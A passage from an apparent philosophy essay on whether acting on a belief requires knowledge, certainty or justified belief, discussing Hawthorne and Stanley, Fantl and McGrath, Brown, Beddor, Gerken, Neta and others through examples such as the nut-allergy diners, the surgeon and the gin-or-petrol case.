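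A defender can say that the woman and the ill man have different kinds of excuse, because she reasoned well and he couldn't. This separates the two cases, but it adds reasoning well as a second standard alongside knowledge, and the second is the only one the woman could have checked at noon.

Logins tries to save the principle without saying that the woman has an excuse. He grades actions from extra praiseworthy through meritorious and blameless to blameworthy, with or without an excuse. The woman's reliance on the timetable is blameless and needs no excuse, but it isn't meritorious, because she was right by luck. In his example of a meritorious action, Peter, who is tired and has no winter tyres, looks up the danger of driving on icy roads and stays at home because of what he learns. Logins then calls it "appropriate" to treat something as a reason only when doing so is meritorious, which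 he says requires knowledge. Part of his support is that hardly anyone on the internet writes "accidentally appropriate", which is weak evidence. He can now answer the complaint that the woman needs no excuse, but he has weakened the principle considerably, because acting on less than knowledge no longer breaks any prohibition and she may leave for the station.

A further defence of the knowledge requirement concerns what it is to have a reason. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is petrol in Iris's glass. That is a reason for her not to drink, but it isn't a reason she *has* until she knows about it. If she thinks it is gin and drinks, her belief explains what she did, but on this view "it is gin" was not one of her reasons, because it was false. Comesaña and McGrath think instead that the mistaken Iris drinks for the same reason as an Iris with real gin in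 her glass. Since the two are in the same state of mind, it is natural to think that the same thing makes drinking reasonable for both. The dispute then depends on whether "her reason" refers to a fact or to how she saw things, and ordinary speech seems to allow both.

### What is left of the principle

If known probabilities can serve as reasons, the principle rarely changes what anyone should do. The driver still goes left and the owner still sells the ticket for $5. The principle's main use is to limit what people treat as settled, which matters when they make further choices or leave a possibility out of a calculation. The lottery case is good evidence that a proposition needs more than a high probability before one may treat it as settled, while the timetable and bird cases are evidence that one needn't know it.

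Ben can use the principle as a check by asking himself, "Do I know that there are no nuts, or do I only know that it's likely?" Another person's challenge often brings out the answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Unger's observation that a speaker who is asked "How do you know?" may retreat from a flat claim to "I think so" or "probably". Suppose the waiter does this and admits that the kitchen leaves the nuts out nine times in ten. Neither diner then knows that there are no nuts, so both have to reason from the 0.9 probability instead. Ben should ask the chef first, but Ann should still eat at once, because she can expect to gain 8.5 units by doing so and only 8 by asking.

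Asking whether one knows something before acting on it can catch hunches, guesses and mere likelihoods, but it won't catch a well-supported belief that happens to be false or true only by luck. When the supplier had mislabelled the flour, Ben could have asked himself this question and sincerely answered that he knew. The woman with the timetable would have said the same.

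## Whether knowing something is enough to act on it

Suppose Ben does know that the dish has no nuts. It then seems that he may eat it, since he has nothing left to find out. Hawthorne and Stanley accept this for choices that depend on the proposition p, and for those choices they strengthen their principle to a biconditional: it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows that p. "Appropriate" here means permitted, so people don't have to treat everything they know as a reason in every decision.

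Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath proposed in 2002 that if you know that p, it shouldn't be a problem to act as if p. More precisely, someone who knows p is rational to prefer one option to another exactly when she would be rational to prefer it on the supposition that p. In *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know* (2014), they say that if you know that p, then p is "warranted enough" to justify the actions it suggests. This rules out only one way an action can be wrong, which is that the person lacks enough evidence for p. In a famous example from William Clifford, a shipowner does wrong in this way when he stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants without evidence that it is seaworthy. A thief who robs a bank because he knows its security is poor also does wrong, but he has all the evidence about the security that he needs.

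The case of Ann and Ben is a problem for all these principles. Ann seems to know from the waiter's word that the dish has no nuts, and Ben has the same evidence, so he seems to know it too. If knowing is enough, he may eat without asking the chef, but he ought to ask. At least one of these claims must be false. Denying that Ann knows would be hard to accept, because most of what people claim to know rests on evidence no better than hers.

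### Why knowledge seems to be enough

People often appeal to knowledge to defend or question a decision. A driver whose passenger objects to a left turn can answer that she knows there is a shortcut. Someone whose spouse wants to leave for the 7.50 film can ask, "Do you know that's when it starts?" Fantl and McGrath find such appeals hard to explain unless knowing something makes it good enough to act on. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, describes a woman who fails to act on what she knows. She has agreed to meet friends at six and knows that the only suitable train leaves at 5.20, but at 5.20 she is still in the office. Her partner can fairly complain that she knew about the train and should have left.

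Brown doesn't think this proves much. If she gives Alison the biggest helping of stew, she can defend herself by saying that Alison is training for a marathon, but that doesn't make marathon training necessary or sufficient for getting the most stew, since someone else at the table might be starving. People also sometimes demand more than knowledge, as when a mother tells her daughter that she shouldn't have stayed so late at a party when she wasn't certain there would be a bus.

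Fantl and McGrath have another argument, which relies less on how people talk. A shipowner and his son agree that a ship is seaworthy. The son accepts this as a reason to believe that it will return safely from a modest voyage, but can't see how it is a reason to believe that an inspection would waste money. Since the inspection tests only for seaworthiness, his position looks absurd. It would be odd if a reason for further beliefs stopped being one as soon as those beliefs concerned what to do.

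The dialogue shows that the son has to treat the two conclusions alike. But he could also do that by withdrawing his agreement that the ship is seaworthy, and someone deciding whether to pay for an inspection might well want to reconsider whether it is.

### Cases in which it seems not to be

In Brown's best-known case, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney that afternoon. Once the patient is anaesthetised, she reads the notes before operating. A student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney to remove. The nurse says that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, given how bad it would be to remove the wrong one.

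In another case, a lecturer leaves an exam meeting and tells a student that she has passed. A colleague objects that the lecturer should have had the pass list in front of her. When the lecturer protests that she knew the result, the colleague replies that knowing it is not the point.

Brown points out that not all knowledge is equally good, which helps explain how someone could need more than knowledge. Two people may both know that a film starts at seven because they read it in the paper, but if one of them has also rung the cinema, that person's knowledge is better.

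The stakes explain why the surgeon should check, as they did for Ben. If removing the wrong kidney is a million times as bad as spending the time to read the notes, reading them is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above one in a million. People ordinarily count as knowing things even when their chance of being wrong is higher than that. Hawthorne and Stanley can't accept this explanation as it stands, because they give known propositions a probability of 1. On their view, a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove has nothing to gain from reading the notes.

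Bets create the same problem for almost anything a person knows. Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her home if she wasn't. If the home is worth £200,000, she should accept only if the probability that she was born in England is above about 0.999995. The problem also arises when the stakes are low. If she stands to win a million-millionth of a penny and to lose £3, she needs the odds that she was born in England to be 300 trillion to 1.

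In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a very competent colleague reviews a patient's scans on an oncologist's day off and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. The oncologist then tells the patient that he has it. She knows the diagnosis, because a doctor can learn one from a reliable colleague, but it seems wrong for her to announce it when she hasn't seen the results and couldn't answer a question about them.

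The patient expects a specialist to understand the grounds for what she tells him. The chance of error doesn't explain what is wrong here, since the colleague may be the better diagnostician. Someone who thinks knowledge is enough can therefore say that the oncologist has failed in a duty to her patient. They can add that she could properly act on the same second-hand knowledge in other ways, such as reserving him a bed. That answer seems right to the extent that the fault lies in how she tells him. It doesn't work for the surgeon, because the nurse is worried that the surgeon might be wrong about the kidney.

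### Whether high stakes take the knowledge away

Defenders of sufficiency can reply that Ben and the surgeon don't know, because too much depends on their being right. This reply relies on pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for her. Two people with the same evidence can then differ in what they know. On this view, Ann knows that the dish has no nuts, but Ben doesn't.

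The standard illustration is a pair of cases by Keith DeRose. Littlejohn's *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, a review of Fantl and McGrath's 2009 book of the same name, quotes them in full. A man drives past his bank on a Friday, sees long queues and suggests to his wife that they pay in their wages on Saturday instead. Two weeks earlier he found the bank open on a Saturday. In the first case, little depends on whether the bank will be open, and he tells her he knows it will be. In the second, they have just written a large cheque that will bounce unless the money is in the account before Monday, and she reminds him that banks change their hours. He is as confident as before, but he says he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure.

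Both answers sound right. Contextualists explain this by saying "know" stands for a more demanding relation in the second conversation. Fantl and McGrath can instead say the word means the same in both, and the man with the cheque lacks the knowledge that the other man has.

Their own examples include two men who overhear that a train is the express. Matt would find the slow train a minor nuisance, so he can just get on. Jeremy will lose a finger if he doesn't reach his bookie in time, so he should check first. They also compare Clifford's shipowner with a visitor to a nautical museum, who reads on a placard that the *Star of Italy*, launched in 1877, is still seaworthy. The visitor finds this mildly interesting and moves on. She seems to know that the ship is seaworthy, but a placard isn't good enough evidence for sending hundreds of people to sea. So if knowledge is enough to act on, a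 shipowner with only that evidence wouldn't know what the visitor knows.

Littlejohn is unconvinced, because people who think they don't know something usually stop believing it, and almost everyone agrees that knowledge requires belief. The man with the cheque may therefore have lost his knowledge simply because he stopped believing the bank would be open. Fantl and McGrath can stipulate that he still believes it, but then Littlejohn no longer finds it clear that the man would be wrong to say "I know". Encroachment also seems to permit strange remarks. In Littlejohn's example, someone says that a friend probably knows where Audrey is if you want to get coffee with her, but is less likely to know if you need to save her from ninjas.

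Extreme bets are a harder test, and Fantl and McGrath respond by comparing them with new evidence. Someone who knows p can infer that any evidence against p is misleading. But she can't use this to dismiss such evidence when it turns up, because by then she no longer knows p. Similarly, they would say, Liz knows where she was born until somebody offers her the bet. But the offer isn't evidence about where she was born, and as Littlejohn points out, it is much less obvious how raising the stakes threatens knowledge than how contrary evidence does.

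Brown adds that philosophers use the claim that knowledge is enough to act on as a premise in arguing for encroachment, so it would be circular to defend that claim against the surgeon case by assuming encroachment. Encroachment also doesn't help with the £3 bet, as Hawthorne and Stanley concede, because hardly anything is at stake.

### What people say when the stakes change

Both sides appeal to what sounds right, so it matters whether most people judge the cases as philosophers do. In the simplest experiment, one group reads a story with low stakes, another reads the same story with high stakes, and both say whether the character knows. Sripada and Stanley did this with the restaurant vignette about pine nuts and reported that stakes affected the answers. Rose and colleagues later gave versions of the bank case to people in many countries and, in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, reported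 little evidence of a substantial effect.

Turri and Buckwalter also asked people how the character ought to act. The answers were closely related to people's judgments about knowledge, and stakes had little direct influence on them. This is some support for a link between knowing and acting, though people might be using the strength of the evidence to answer both questions.

More recently, Dinges and Zakkou found that people were more inclined to take back a claim to know something after the stakes had risen. This may support encroachment, but people may also take back a claim because it now seems reckless to have made it, without thinking that it was false. The evidence is therefore mixed, and it is weakest for the direct effect that the bank cases were supposed to demonstrate. Even a large effect would only show how people use the word "know", which wouldn't settle whether the surgeon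 should read the notes.

### Combining things one knows

Encroachment also raises a problem for the natural view that one can come to know something by deducing it from several things one knows. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine a choice between options A and B. Option B carries no risk of a fine. Option A costs £10 if law x is in force, and another £10 if law y is in force. You are 0.9 confident that each law is in force and 0.8 confident that both are.

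They leave the value of A open and say only that suitable values are easy to find. (They also say that you prefer A because the risk of two fines is "pretty low", which is odd when that risk is 0.8.) Suppose A is worth £19.50 more to you than B before any fines. If law x is in force, the probability of law y is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so the expected fines are £10 plus £8.89. The other figures follow in the same way:

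| What you take for granted | Expected fines for A | Advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £18.00 | £1.50 |
| Law x is in force | £18.89 | £0.61 |
| Law y is in force | £18.89 | £0.61 |
| Both are in force | £20.00 | −£0.50 |

On Fantl and McGrath's principle, you can know that law x is in force and know that law y is, because taking either one for granted leaves your preference unchanged. But you can't know that both are in force, even if you have just deduced it from what you know about each, because taking both for granted reverses your preference. Hawthorne and Stanley avoid this result because they give everything known a probability of 1, and if each law has a probability of 1, so do both together.

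Their solution brings back the problem of Liz's bets, since a probability of 1 justifies betting at any odds. Risks also add up on any view that lets a person know something and still have a small chance of being wrong, not just on views that accept encroachment. If Ben relied on a hundred independent premises, each 0.99 probable, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 0.37. When a decision needs several premises at once, the probability that all of them are true has to be high enough.

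### Whether the surgeon has some other reason to check

Other replies grant that the surgeon knows which kidney it is. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that in such cases a person may know something without knowing that she knows it. She then meets the standard for acting but can't tell that she does, so it wouldn't be surprising if our intuitions became hazy. Brown replies that the argument for this kind of ignorance applies to borderline cases of knowledge, and Liz's knowledge that she was born in England isn't borderline.

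Hawthorne and Stanley also suggest that we are criticising the person's character. Someone who acts so readily on what she knows would also act when she only thought she knew, which could be disastrous. Brown answers that if such cases could easily arise, the person's present belief isn't safe either, and so on a widespread view isn't knowledge. If such cases are rare, the habit may not be a fault. We don't think worse of people for crossing roads that look clear, even though some are very occasionally killed doing so.

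The comparison with crossing roads is weaker for the surgeon than for most people, because never crossing a road would be a great inconvenience, while reading the notes takes a minute. A habit that rarely leads to disaster can still be bad if giving it up would take almost no effort.

Ram Neta argues that the surgeon has a separate reason to check. She can reason that the left kidney is diseased and has to be dealt with, and also that surgeons must double-check before any operation of this kind. Jonathan Ichikawa similarly argues that a known fact may be a reason without being a *good enough* reason. The disease in the left kidney is a reason to remove it, but a step as drastic as removing a kidney may require a stronger one.

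Vollet (2024), in *Insufficient reasons insufficient to rescue the knowledge norm of practical reasoning*, illustrates this idea with a judge who has very strong evidence that Bill is guilty. A demon will kill the judge if he sentences anyone on evidence that leaves any possibility of innocence. Bill's guilt may be a perfectly good reason for the judge to get someone else to pass sentence, but it isn't sufficient reason for him to do it himself.

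Vollet nevertheless thinks that this reply gets the surgeon wrong. The nurse appeals to how terrible it would be to remove the wrong kidney, not to a rule of surgery, and that is a reason to check only if there is a relevant possibility that the surgeon is mistaken. But relying on a premise, as Locke roughly defines it, means ignoring for the moment the possibility that it is false. If that possibility is relevant, the surgeon may not ignore it, and so may not rely on the premise that the left kidney is diseased.

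A defender could deny that relying on p means ignoring the possibility of not-p. They would then have to explain in another way why reasoning from both "the left kidney is diseased" and "it may not be the left kidney" is so unstable, and how relying on p differs from relying on "p is very likely".

Neta could also answer that hospitals have such rules because surgeons sometimes make mistakes, and that the rules bind even a surgeon who has made none. This is true of many rules in real hospitals. But Brown could change the example to a hospital without the rule, and the surgeon should surely still look at the notes. Liz also has no professional duty to decline bets about her birthplace.

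### Requiring certainty

If the surgeon needs more than knowledge, perhaps she needs certainty. Beddor distinguishes psychological certainty, which is the highest possible confidence in something, from epistemic certainty. A proposition is epistemically certain for a person when her epistemic position permits her to be psychologically certain of it. He argues that relying on a proposition requires being psychologically certain of it, because anyone who has doubts about whether a shop is open is really relying on "it is very likely open". So a person may rely on p only if she may be psychologically certain of p. Beddor concludes that in a decision that depends on p, a person may rely on p if and only if p is epistemically certain for her.

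Vollet reaches the same norm by asking which of two conflicting premises a person should drop. Someone concludes that she should take an umbrella because it is raining, then adds that it might not be raining. This undermines her premise that it is raining. If she starts with "it might not be raining" and adds "it is raining", the doubt doesn't disappear in the same way. Vollet explains that she can stop using "it is raining" as a premise without denying that it is raining, but she has to decide that "it might not be raining" is false to give it up. When people have to drop one of two premises, they should make the smaller change.

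The norm is a rival to the knowledge norm only if one can know something that isn't certain. Beddor gives the example of a student who hasn't revised and doubts every answer he gives in an oral exam, although all of them are correct. The examiner might well say that the student knew the answers, but would hardly say that he knew them with certainty. "Lena knows for certain" also seems to mean more than "Lena knows", whereas "affluent" sounds redundant in "wealthy and affluent".

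Beddor's favourite evidence is a quiz adapted from Blake Roeber, in which the prize is only a keychain with a bottle opener. You pick a true proposition from each of a hundred pairs. In one pair, the first proposition is that Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*, and the second is that either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote it. You may know both, but you should pick the second, because it can't be false. Beddor thinks comparing the two makes you notice that the second is more certain, which raises the standard for certainty so that the first no longer meets it. Choosing by expected value gives the same answer more simply, so long as a person who knows who wrote the book still has a tiny chance of being wrong.

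The obvious objection is that almost nothing is certain. Peter Unger argued in 1975 that "certain" is an absolute term like "flat". It sounds wrong to call a table flat and add that it could be flatter, or to call something certain and add that it could be more certain. By that standard, little is certain except perhaps logical truths and one's own existence, so Ann would not be entitled to rely on what the waiter told her.

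Beddor replies, following David Lewis, that the same reasoning would show that no pavement is flat, since a desk is flatter. We call a pavement flat when its bumps are too small to matter for present purposes. Similarly, Beddor thinks a proposition is certain in a given context if it is true in every *relevant* possibility that the person's epistemic position leaves open. This is a contextualist view of "certain", and Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, agrees that "certain" depends on context in a way that "know" does not. In the same way, a knife can count as clean for chopping vegetables but not for surgery. On this view, Ann and Ben can both know that the dish has no nuts, while only Ann may treat it as certain.

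Brown would say that the required standard varies, so that sometimes knowledge is enough, sometimes less will do, and sometimes a person needs more. Beddor objects that she needs to explain how circumstances set the standard, and that the quiz shows stakes alone don't set it. His own view raises a similar question, since something has to determine which possibilities are relevant. He answers that practical matters and other constraints both play a part. One constraint is that anything certain must also be something the person knows or is in a position to know, so Mindy, whose bet on snow was his objection to practical certainty, may not assume that it will snow.

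He also thinks that mentioning a possibility tends to make it relevant. If Ann starts wondering whether the waiter misheard her, she may lose her right to rely on there being no nuts. This will seldom change what she should do, though, because it may still be certain that nuts are very unlikely, which for her is reason enough to eat.

Beddor tentatively suggests that this could also explain the effect of stakes, because people who realise how bad a mistake would be tend to think of ways they could be wrong. But that makes the standard depend too much on what occurs to someone. A surgeon who never thinks about mistakes could then be entitled to operate at once, while a more conscientious colleague with the same evidence would have to read the notes. To avoid this, the harm of removing the wrong kidney has to raise the standard whether or not the surgeon thinks about it.

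## Whether justified belief is enough to act on

Some philosophers think that acting on a belief requires less than knowledge. On their view, the woman who trusted the hacked timetable did nothing that needs excusing, because her belief was justified. Assessing a belief by this standard means finding out what it rests on, whether those grounds support it, and whether the person knows anything that defeats them. If Ben relies on an allergen sheet to conclude that a dish contains no nuts, the sheet has to be for the current version of the dish, not last month's. If he has also seen the chef chopping almonds over the pan, the sheet is no longer enough to justify his belief.

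Having good grounds for a belief doesn't help if the belief rests on something else, as with Ben's horoscope. Leite adds in *On Justifying and Being Justified* that people can miss the relevance of evidence they have and believe the right thing out of wishful thinking.

### Reliable beliefs without grounds

Internalists want Ben to have grounds he could cite if asked, whereas externalists can accept a method that in fact produces true beliefs, even if he can't say anything about it.

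Laurence BonJour argued against externalism with a series of stories about clairvoyants. In one, Samantha believes for no reason that she is clairvoyant, and she comes to believe that the president is in New York. He is there and her power is reliable, but she has evidence that he is somewhere else. Externalists can explain what is wrong with her belief. Alvin Goldman, for example, added the condition that the person had no other reliable process available that would have stopped her from holding the belief. Samantha doesn't meet this condition, because she could have paid attention to the evidence.

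This condition doesn't help with Norman, whose clairvoyance is just as reliable. He has no evidence for or against having this power, and none about where the president is. BonJour thinks Norman is still irresponsible to believe that the president is in New York, and that the belief is therefore not justified.

BonJour also supposes that Norman has ordinary evidence, good but not good enough for knowledge, that the attorney general is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet a fortune or his life on where either the president or the attorney general is, it seems more reasonable for him to act on his belief about the attorney general, even though his belief about the president comes from a more reliable source.

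Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that these arguments depend on a questionable idea of rational and responsible belief. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, objects that they assume we can easily separate how things seem to a person from the psychological processes that produce her beliefs. Either reply might save externalism about knowledge. The bet is harder to explain away, because Norman has to choose between two beliefs and has evidence only for the one about the attorney general. BonJour's general point, in a passage in Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, is that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion".

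A friend who has checked 300 of Norman's pronouncements and found them all correct could sensibly bet on his belief about the president. She has evidence that Norman lacks, his track record, and he would have it too if she showed it to him. Someone who has evidence that a belief is reliable can therefore use it to guide a decision, whether or not the belief is their own.

### The norms of Gerken, Neta and Littlejohn

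Mikkel Gerken's norm requires warrant, a kind of support that comes in degrees and that a false belief can have. Under this norm, as Vollet reports in *The Warrant Account and the Prominence of 'Know'* (2018), a person may use a belief as a reason for acting only if her warrant for it is adequate to the context in which she is deliberating. How much warrant she needs depends on the stakes, the urgency of the decision, the other options, the evidence she could still get, and her social role.

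In one of Gerken's examples, a woman turns on the television because she believes a match has started. Her only evidence is a vague memory of a stranger telling her the kick-off time in a bar, while both were tipsy. Gerken thinks this is enough for her to act on the belief, since being wrong would do her almost no harm. But she would also turn on the television if she thought only that the match *might* have started, and she knows that it might have. So the example doesn't clearly show that such weak evidence entitles her to treat it as settled that the match has started.

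Gerken also has to explain why people talk so much about knowledge when they assess actions. He thinks that in normal cases the warrant needed for knowledge is often necessary for acting and very often sufficient, which makes "Does she know?" a good rule of thumb. Vollet objects that, by Gerken's own standard, decisions like turning on the television require less warrant than knowledge does, and we make such decisions all the time. We would then expect the rule of thumb to be too strict much of the time. It is hard to settle how often, and Vollet knows of no systematic study even of how often people use "know" when they assess actions.

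In *Discursive justification and skepticism*, Gerken (2012) adds an internalist requirement for assertion, arguing that speakers should be able to give reasons for believing what they assert. That may explain what was wrong when Lackey's oncologist announced a diagnosis she had only heard from a colleague.

Under Ram Neta's norm, when a choice depends on p, a person may treat p as a reason if and only if she justifiably believes that she *knows* p. Littlejohn (2009), in *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action*, retells Neta's main example. Aliens have replaced most people in your area with emotionless doubles. You should buy your partner flowers if you are loved, and buy yourself beer if you aren't. Your partner is real and loves you, but you could so easily have been living with a double that you arguably don't know you are loved. It still hardly seems wrong to buy the flowers because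 you are loved.

One difficulty for Neta is that a person can lose her justification for believing that she knows p for reasons unrelated to p. Henning, in *An Epistemic Modal Norm of Practical Reasoning*, imagines someone with strong evidence that a friend is in trouble. A philosopher asks him whether his state of mind satisfies the concept of knowledge, and he can't answer. He is as sure as before that his friend needs him, but he may no longer be justified in believing that he knows it. It would be absurd for him to stay at home for that reason. Henning uses the example against many norms, because most of them add a rule for people who can't tell whether they comply. It applies most directly to Neta's norm, which makes the belief about knowledge part of the requirement itself.

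In another version, the man can't bear the thought that his friend is in trouble, so he refuses to believe it. If a norm requires belief, he isn't permitted to treat his friend's trouble as a reason, so his irrationality excuses him from going. This counts against both Neta's norm and the knowledge norm. A norm based on the evidence available to him, rather than on what he believes, could avoid the problem, but Henning thinks the philosopher's question would then arise about the evidence.

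Littlejohn (2009), in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, holds that a belief must be justified and true to be fit to act on, but need not be knowledge. His example is Audrey, who owes Cooper ten dollars and pays him back in a place full of counterfeit money. Neither of them knows about the counterfeits, and her notes happen to be genuine. Her belief that she has repaid him is justified and true, but on the usual view it isn't knowledge. Littlejohn can't see what she has done wrong, and it is hard to disagree.

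Littlejohn defends the truth requirement with a variant of the case in which a guard has orders to shoot escaping prisoners. The guard takes aim at a man who looks exactly like an escaping prisoner. A second guard knows that the man is an actor preparing for a role, and is permitted to spray the first guard with mace to stop him. Littlejohn concludes that the first guard was about to do something he ought not to, and that his reasonable mistake is only an excuse. The example shows that other people may prevent the shooting, but they could have that right because the actor is about to be shot, even if nothing was wrong with the guard's reasoning.

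Littlejohn thinks people can go wrong in two ways, by bringing about something bad or by not caring whether they do. With beliefs, this means being mistaken or being careless about the truth. Audrey is neither, and he sees no reason to demand that she also be right by more than luck.

### Gin or petrol

Bernard Williams (1981) described a man who wants a gin and tonic and reasonably believes that the petrol in his glass is gin. Suppose Iris makes the same mistake at a party, because the barman poured her drink from a gin bottle that somebody had filled with petrol. In a second version, a friend has swapped her glass for one of real gin without her noticing, so "this is gin" is true by luck. The table shows whether each norm permits her to treat "this is gin" as a reason for drinking, assuming she would reasonably say that she knows it is gin. The last column gives the verdicts on the woman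 with the television.

| What the norm requires | Petrol, on good grounds | Gin, but true by luck | Match started, on a vague memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No | No | No |
| Justified belief that one knows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Justified true belief | No | Yes | No |
| Warrant adequate to the context | Yes, if her grounds are strong enough for the risk | Yes, if her grounds are strong enough for the risk | Yes |

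Nobody thinks Iris is to blame for drinking the petrol, but those who answer "no" in that column say that she needs an excuse.

Littlejohn also argues against letting people act on justified falsehoods in another way. Suppose you ought to go but have excellent, misleading evidence that you ought to stay. On Neta's norm, you may treat "I ought to stay" as a reason for sticking your foot in the closing door. Littlejohn finds this absurd, because you aren't permitted to stay. The argument is weaker if what you ought to do depends on your evidence, as it does when you choose by expected value. Misleading evidence about the facts could then make it true that you ought to stay. The argument would then apply only to someone misled about what her own evidence supports.

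Littlejohn seems to have changed his mind since. He lists his own work from 2013 among the defences of knowledge norms in *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology* (2018). Others, such as Simion (2025) in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, explain justification itself in terms of knowledge. On such accounts, justification and knowledge can't be wholly independent standards.

### Whether a falsehood can be one's reason

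The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates John Hyman, Maria Alvarez and Littlejohn with the view that one has a reason only if one knows the fact in question. On this view, "this is gin" can't be Iris's reason for drinking petrol that she mistakes for gin. Comesaña and McGrath defend the opposite view in *Having False Reasons*. Mark Schroeder had already prepared the way in *Having reasons* (2007) by rejecting the idea that having a reason consists in there being a reason that is somehow within one's grasp.

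Comesaña and McGrath replace the petrol with plain tonic water, in case the danger of petrol affects what the drinker is justified in believing. Bernie is at a party where the bar offers gin and tonic and good Belgian ale. He slightly prefers the gin and tonic and reaches for a glass. In one version the glass contains gin and tonic, and in the other it contains only tonic because the barman forgot the gin.

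Their argument starts from the principle that a person acts rationally only if he acts for reasons he has that make the act reasonable. Bernie seems equally rational in both versions, and the same thought moves him to reach for the glass. So he must have the same reason both times, even though in the second version it is false that the glass contains gin.

Someone who thinks reasons must be facts has to find a fact that could be Bernie's reason in both versions. One candidate is that he *believes* the glass contains gin, but he is thinking about the drink, not his beliefs. Other candidates are that the glass *probably* contains gin, or that it has a slice of lemon on the rim and stands among other alcoholic drinks. Comesaña and McGrath answer that these are weaker reasons than "it contains gin". If Bernie had only these reasons, it would be less rational for him to reach for the glass, and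 perhaps he ought to take the ale, since he knows what is in the bottle.

A weaker reason may still be strong enough to act on. Suppose that a gin and tonic is worth 10 to Bernie, the ale 9 and plain tonic 5. If his evidence makes it 0.95 probable that the glass contains gin and tonic rather than plain tonic, the glass has an expected value of 9.75 and he should take it. If the ale were worth 9.9, he should take the ale in both versions of the case, because his evidence is the same in each. This explains the choice about the ale without appealing to false reasons, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Bernie isn't thinking about probabilities at all.

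The argument against false reasons is that if p is a reason Bernie has to reach for the glass, then there is a reason for him to reach for it, namely p, and there can't be such a reason unless p is true. Comesaña and McGrath reply that "there is" can be read in two ways. Scientists say there are several explanations of a result even when at most one of them is true. Comesaña and McGrath think that, in the same sense, there can be a false consideration in favour of reaching for the glass.

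Ordinary speech gives some support to each side. Suppose Sally turned down a job because she wrongly believed that she had a second offer. It sounds bad to say that her reason was the second offer but that there was no such offer. It sounds much better to give her reason and then explain that her source was lying. One can also hold that only facts are reasons and change the principle about rationality, so that a person acts rationally if what she takes to be a fact would be a good enough reason if it were true. Bernie then acts rationally on a merely apparent reason. Both sides can agree about how well he reasoned and still disagree about whether a norm of action should require more than good reasoning.

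### How much justification is enough

The main objection to justification norms is that calling a belief "justified" assumes an unstated threshold for how strong its grounds must be. The case of Ann and Ben raises the same problem here as it did for knowledge. If the grounds they share justify the belief, Ben may eat without asking the chef. If justification required grounds strong enough for Ben, Ann would be unjustified in believing most of what people tell her.

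Gerken avoids this by letting the required warrant vary with the context, but "adequate to the context" doesn't help Ben until someone specifies how much warrant is adequate. A critic can say that the action threshold, L/(L + G), specifies this, and that Ben's grounds only supply the probability to compare with it.

The reply is that a norm of action ought to vary with the stakes. A rule against driving faster than the road allows is a perfectly good rule, although it names no speed. Nor does the formula make grounds unnecessary, because they determine which probability goes into it. (Purely statistical evidence may also make a belief highly probable without justifying it.)

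In the petrol case, it is easy to set the threshold too high. Suppose gin is worth 1 unit more to Iris than the ale, and petrol would leave her 2,000 units worse off than the ale. If a glass without gin were bound to contain petrol, the probability of gin would have to be at least 2,000/2,001, or about 0.9995. But Iris has no reason to suspect petrol. Suppose that, on her evidence, a glass without gin would contain plain tonic 999 times in 1,000, and that tonic is 3 units worse than the ale. Her average loss if the glass doesn't contain gin is then about 5 units, and her threshold is only about 0.83. She should use this second figure because she has to decide on the evidence she has, even though the glass does contain petrol. If the relevant stakes are the ones her evidence supports, Comesaña and McGrath needn't have worried about the petrol.

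Fantl and McGrath think that justification, like knowledge, depends on what is at stake. According to *Do Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know?* (2014), they hold that a justified belief warrants acting in the ways it suggests, so if Ben isn't warranted in eating, his belief isn't justified. On their view, justified belief is always enough to act on, but one can't tell whether Ben's belief is justified without first working out what he stands to lose.

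Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, argues that scientists can properly act on propositions they believe to be false but close enough to the truth for their purposes. This would be a counterexample to all norms that require knowledge, warrant or justified belief. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics might be an example. But she might instead be acting on the proposition that Newton's equations are accurate enough for bridges, which she does justifiably believe.

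### Misleading grounds and late ones

Ben's belief passed this check even when the supplier had mislabelled the flour. He could easily miss the mistake because the waiter, the chef and the allergen sheet looked like three separate pieces of evidence. If each source missed nuts one time in twenty when a dish contained them, three independent sources would all miss them one time in 8,000. But if the waiter and the chef were repeating the sheet, and the sheet was copied from the supplier's label, all three would be wrong together one time in twenty. Asking where each source got its information would have helped Ben more than asking a fourth person in the same kitchen.

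People also find grounds for a belief after forming it. Suppose Ben is hungry, decides that a dish looks safe and eats half of it before noticing an allergen sheet that lists no nuts. The sheet can justify him in finishing the dish, but eating the first half was still reckless. If asked later why he ate, he may sincerely mention the sheet. The philosopher Sandis notes that people sometimes confabulate the considerations on which they acted, so Ben's account is weak evidence of what his belief rested on. Better evidence would be what he had read before he started eating and whether he would have stopped if the sheet had listed almonds.

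## Checking whether the belief could easily have been false

On the morning the almonds ran out, the waiter's answer was well supported but true only by luck. To notice this kind of luck, Ben has to ask what the waiter would have told him if things had gone slightly differently.

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and it is close if it differs little from the actual world. A belief is safe if it is true in all or nearly all the close worlds in which the person forms it by the same method. Worlds in which the person doesn't form the belief don't affect whether it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees a car coming. She could easily have been looking at a squirrel in a tree and formed no belief about the car, but that possibility doesn't make her belief unsafe.

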